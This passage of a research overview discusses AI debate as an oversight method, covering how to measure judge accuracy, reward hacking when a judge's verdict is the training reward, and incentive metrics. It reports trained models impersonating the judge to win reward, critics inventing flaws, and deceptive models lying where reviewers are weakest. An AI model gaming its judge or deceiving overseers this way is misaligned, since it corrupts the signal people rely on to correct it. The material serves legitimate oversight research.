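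On Sonnet's 198 ordinary answers, accepting every answer was correct 10 more times than Haiku's review, a lead of about 5 percentage points. Haiku was right about more than 90% of the deceptive answers, while accepting every answer would get all of them wrong. Haiku's review would therefore label more answers correctly than accepting every answer if more than about 5% of the answers were deceptive.

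That estimate assumes a deceptive model lies on random questions. A model trying to avoid detection would lie on the questions where the reviewer is weakest, which would lower w. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, compared with 6% and 9% of its deliberate lies. With only 47 honest mistakes, the difference could be chance, but it would make sense if honest mistakes are concentrated on difficult questions, where the reviewer also struggles.

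Oversight matters most on the questions the strong model gets wrong, and average accuracy can hide how a method performs on them. Besides S, a study should report r and w separately, with the number of questions behind each. For users who mainly need to catch serious errors, a debate method with high w may be worth developing even if its overall score is below S. A method with low w helps these users little, even if its overall score is close to S.

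The number of wrong answers limits how precisely a study can measure w. With 128 questions per dataset, Kenton and colleagues' model got about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 text-only questions with shared information and 37 image questions wrong. If w were 50%, the 95% margins of error would be about 14, 10 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so measuring w takes more questions. At S = 97%, an experimenter needs more than 3,000 questions to find 100 that the model gets wrong. To avoid holding a debate on every question, the experimenter can ask the model all of them directly, run debates on those it gets wrong and a random sample of those it gets right, and then combine r and w using the value of S from the full set. This takes fewer debates to measure w, but at w = 50% the judge would need an r above 98.5% to do better than trusting the model's answer,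 and checking that takes debates on many questions the model got right.

Some of the wrong answers will be slips the model wouldn't repeat. A debate might correct them, but so might asking the model again. To separate slips from consistent errors, the experimenter can ask each question several times and report w for the questions on which the model's majority answer is wrong.

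## Reference conditions when judgments are used as a training reward

The comparisons so far scored answers from models that had not learned from the judge. But debate is mainly a proposal for training models, with the judge's verdict as the reward, and the debate is not needed once training is over. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the first debater's opening answer at deployment. The quality of that answer after training is therefore the relevant measure. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges labelled finished solutions, did not study the labels' value for training.

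A judge's accuracy in a test can be a poor guide to its value in training. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes, approving 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. It is only 80% accurate, but right solutions get far more reward on average than wrong ones, so training pushes the model towards them. A second judge is always right, except that it approves any solution containing a certain shortcut. If the untrained model uses the shortcut in 2% of its solutions, this judge is at least 98% accurate. But the shortcut gets full reward even on problems the model can't solve, so training will teach the model to use it there.

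Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward instead of doing the task better. It is a particular danger in RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), where an AI judge supplies the reward and the model in training gets very many attempts to exploit the judge's errors.

### What replaces J and S

In a training study, every score is the accuracy of a model's own answers to new questions. Each score is therefore a version of S, differing only in what the model learned from.

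| Question | Compare the model trained through debate with |
|---|---|
| Did training help at all? | the same model before training |
| Did the opponent help? | the same model trained on the judge's unaided verdicts |
| How much did the judge's mistakes cost? | the same model trained on correct labels |

The second condition serves the same purpose as J and can be set up in two ways. The judge can answer each question itself, with the model rewarded for agreeing. A model that learned this perfectly would score only J. Alternatively, the judge can mark the model's solution, which is the training counterpart of answer-only judging. This is the harder baseline to beat if the judge is better at marking solutions than at producing them.

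### A stronger model and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. Several members of the team had also worked on the untrained comparisons by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues two years earlier.

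In the single-player baseline, the model thinks privately and writes a solution. The judge reads the problem and the solution, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward is the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. The critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution. The third condition, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer against the answer key. The other two conditions use the key only to measure results.

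The paper reports that the judge, Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that.

| Condition | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts, no critic (peak) | 72.6% |
| Trained through debate (peak) | 74.7% |
| Trained on correct labels (peak) | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. The floor in this calculation is the peak of the single-player baseline, and the ceiling is the peak of training on correct labels:

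(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

So the 45% measures what the critic added, about two points of accuracy, to a model that had already learned from the judge. If the floor is instead the judge's accuracy of 66.7%, debate recovers 76% of the gap and the single-player baseline recovers 56%. The untrained model would be a slightly lower floor, which would make both shares slightly larger.

The ceiling is uncertain too, because it comes from a single training run, while the baseline has three and debate has four. If the ceiling were at the lower end of that run's 95% interval (75.9%), debate would have recovered 0.66 of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

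### After the peak

The researchers consider the higher peak less important than how accuracy changed afterwards. As training continued, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas debate's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a team that had one would train on it directly. Without one, a team could easily train past the peak, so the 45% figure probably understates how much debate would help in practice.

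To track the hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN the number of right solutions it rejects. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems, and the judge accepts 665 of the right solutions and 90 of the wrong ones. The reward, which is the share of solutions accepted, is 75.5%, and the MCC is 0.69. If the model then learns to make its wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might accept 686 right solutions and 240 wrong ones. The reward rises to 92.6% and the MCC falls to 0.32, although the model still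 solves the same 700 problems.

The real baseline showed this pattern. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the model's solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward also rose on problems the model hadn't trained on, so testing it on new problems without an answer key would not have revealed the hacking. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

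Some of that delay in hacking may come from slower learning rather than from the critic. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Running the single-player baseline at the lower learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from the learning rate.

### What an untrained consultancy comparison misses

Assigned consultancy is meant to imitate a model that has learned to win a judge's approval. But an untrained consultant is only following a prompt and has had no chance to learn that particular judge's errors. The single-player baseline shows which of the judge's errors a model learns to exploit when doing so is rewarded, and how long this takes. In this baseline, training on the judge's verdicts first improved the model's mathematics and later made it worse, and a comparison without training would miss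 both changes.

Prompts also mattered less than rewards. In one experiment, the model was prompted to give convincing wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The critic's default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it received no reward when the judge approved the solution. A critic that is honest in a test may therefore not stay honest once training rewards it only for objecting.

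The baseline is also close to the trained open consultancy that Fabien Roger proposed. Debate beat the baseline on these problems. That is evidence against Roger's expectation, but it isn't conclusive, because he was predicting results on QuALITY and wanted to train the judge first.

The researchers tried to improve the baseline by showing the judge two solutions at once or by making the model write in short numbered steps, but both changes made the results worse.

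A critic that doesn't learn would be another useful reference condition. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, which suggested to them that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But they also cite other researchers who approximated training by selecting the best of many samples and found that optimising the critic added little. Without a frozen critic for comparison, researchers can't tell whether a study's gains come from competition or just from showing the judge a critique.

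### Word limits, weaker judges and an extra round

Debate training failed when the critic could write as much as it liked. The critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The positive result therefore applies to a debate that the researchers had adjusted until neither side could easily fool the judge.

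They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. In the single-player baseline, the model quickly hacked this judge. Debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal from the solver did best, on both the judge's MCC and the model's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the model's accuracy nearly matched what it reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

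The extra round gave no advantage with the ordinary judge, as in the test-time studies where later speeches added nothing. The weakened judge may have needed the rebuttal because it couldn't check the critic's claims. The critic often invented flaws and misquoted the solution, and the judge was easily swayed until the solver could answer. However, the solver's rebuttals were also poorly argued, relying on capital letters and accusations.

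In a further experiment, the researchers trained the critic with correct labels while the solver stayed frozen. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. Either problem could be one reason debate did not reach the ceiling.

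### Earlier training on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first debate training that clearly made a judge more accurate. Their debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, that argued about QuALITY stories the judge couldn't see. It learned first from transcripts of earlier debates and then by playing against itself. At each turn, it wrote two versions of its speech. Each version's score came from the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, and training made the higher-scoring version more likely.

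The trained model won 67% of its debates against the other checkpoints, up from 31% before self-play, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, with the judge siding with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Training didn't improve accuracy in double consultancy either.

After self-play, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Consultants quoted less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

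This experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not the model's own answers, because the experimenters assigned the sides. Before self-play, Arnesen and colleagues also asked the debater which answer it would choose to defend, and it chose correctly on 66% of questions. After a debate, the judge was right on 82.5% of the questions where the debater had chosen correctly and on 65.7% of the rest. In the notation of the previous section, S = 66%, r = 82.5% and w = 65.7%, so the judge's overall accuracy after debate was about 77%, 11 points higher than trusting the debater's choice would give. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the debater had trained to argue rather than to answer, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was a more capable model whose only disadvantage was not having the story.

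### Better answers despite a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained models on mathematics with a weaker judge, using a single-player baseline and correct labels as the ceiling. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within this limit.

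A model can learn from a judge whose accuracy is falling. Suppose the critic's objections persuade the judge to reject most solutions, so that it accepts only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, the judge is 48% accurate, which is worse than a coin toss. But a right solution earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favors right answers.

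### Scoring the incentive itself

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this difference in reward directly. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the true one, and p_F the probability it gives when the model argues for the false one. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A model gains nothing from honesty when the ASD is zero, and it gains from lying when the ASD is negative.

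The experiments used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. As written in the paper, it simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). The table applies it to the judge from the consultancy example, who is right 70% of the time alone and 68% after a debate, and who takes 60% of a consultant's answers on trust. The strong model is right 88% of the time. The judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so p_T and p_F are shares of questions.

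| Protocol | p_T | p_F | Accuracy | 2(p_T − p_F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the model | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0 |
| Open consultancy | 88% | 72% | 80.8% | 0.32 |
| Judge alone | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Debate | 68% | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Assigned consultancy | 88% | 72% | 58% | 0.32 |

If the judge always believes the model, accuracy is highest but the score is lowest, because the model would earn as much for lying as for telling the truth. Open and assigned consultancy get the same score despite a gap of almost 23 points in accuracy, because the score doesn't depend on how often the model currently chooses the correct answer. The judge-alone score is what a model would earn by agreeing with the judge's unaided answer.

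Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by accuracy. But when the consultant argues for each answer half the time, accuracy is ½ + (p_T − p_F)/2, so the squared-error version ranks the bottom three rows in the same order as accuracy does. The logarithmic version can give a different order. The judge in the 0.8 and 0.6 example gives the truth an average probability of 60%. An unaided judge who always gives the truth 60% has the same average but a higher ASD (0.41 against 0.29).

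The measure also has an advantage on hidden-text tasks, where a judge who can't see the story is otherwise a very weak baseline. If that judge gives both answers 50%, its ASD is zero, which is the right score because training a model to agree with that judge would teach the model nothing about the story.

The researchers ran a small test with 100 grade-school math questions, GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and stronger models, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate had the highest ASD. A single argument that the judge read without replying, which they use as a simplified model of RLHF, did not beat the judge alone. Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the model, did worse than both. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave the model more chances to manipulate the judge.

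The average ASD can be positive even when lying earns a higher reward than honesty on some questions. If the squared-error score is +1 on 80% of questions and −1 on the other 20%, the average is 0.6, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest reward by lying on the 20%. Studies could report the share of questions with a negative score alongside the average.

The scores also depend on models that are prompted to tell the truth or lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only as good as the models' imitation of honesty and dishonesty. Training teaches models ways of persuading the judge that they were not prompted to use, so a score measured before training may no longer hold, and an experimenter would need to measure it again at several points during training.

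All of these measurements need questions with known answers, but developers most want to use AI judges in areas that lack such questions, such as open-ended research. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge and replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of training. The ceiling would then be only as reliable as that model, and a debater that learned to mislead the small judge might mislead the larger model too.
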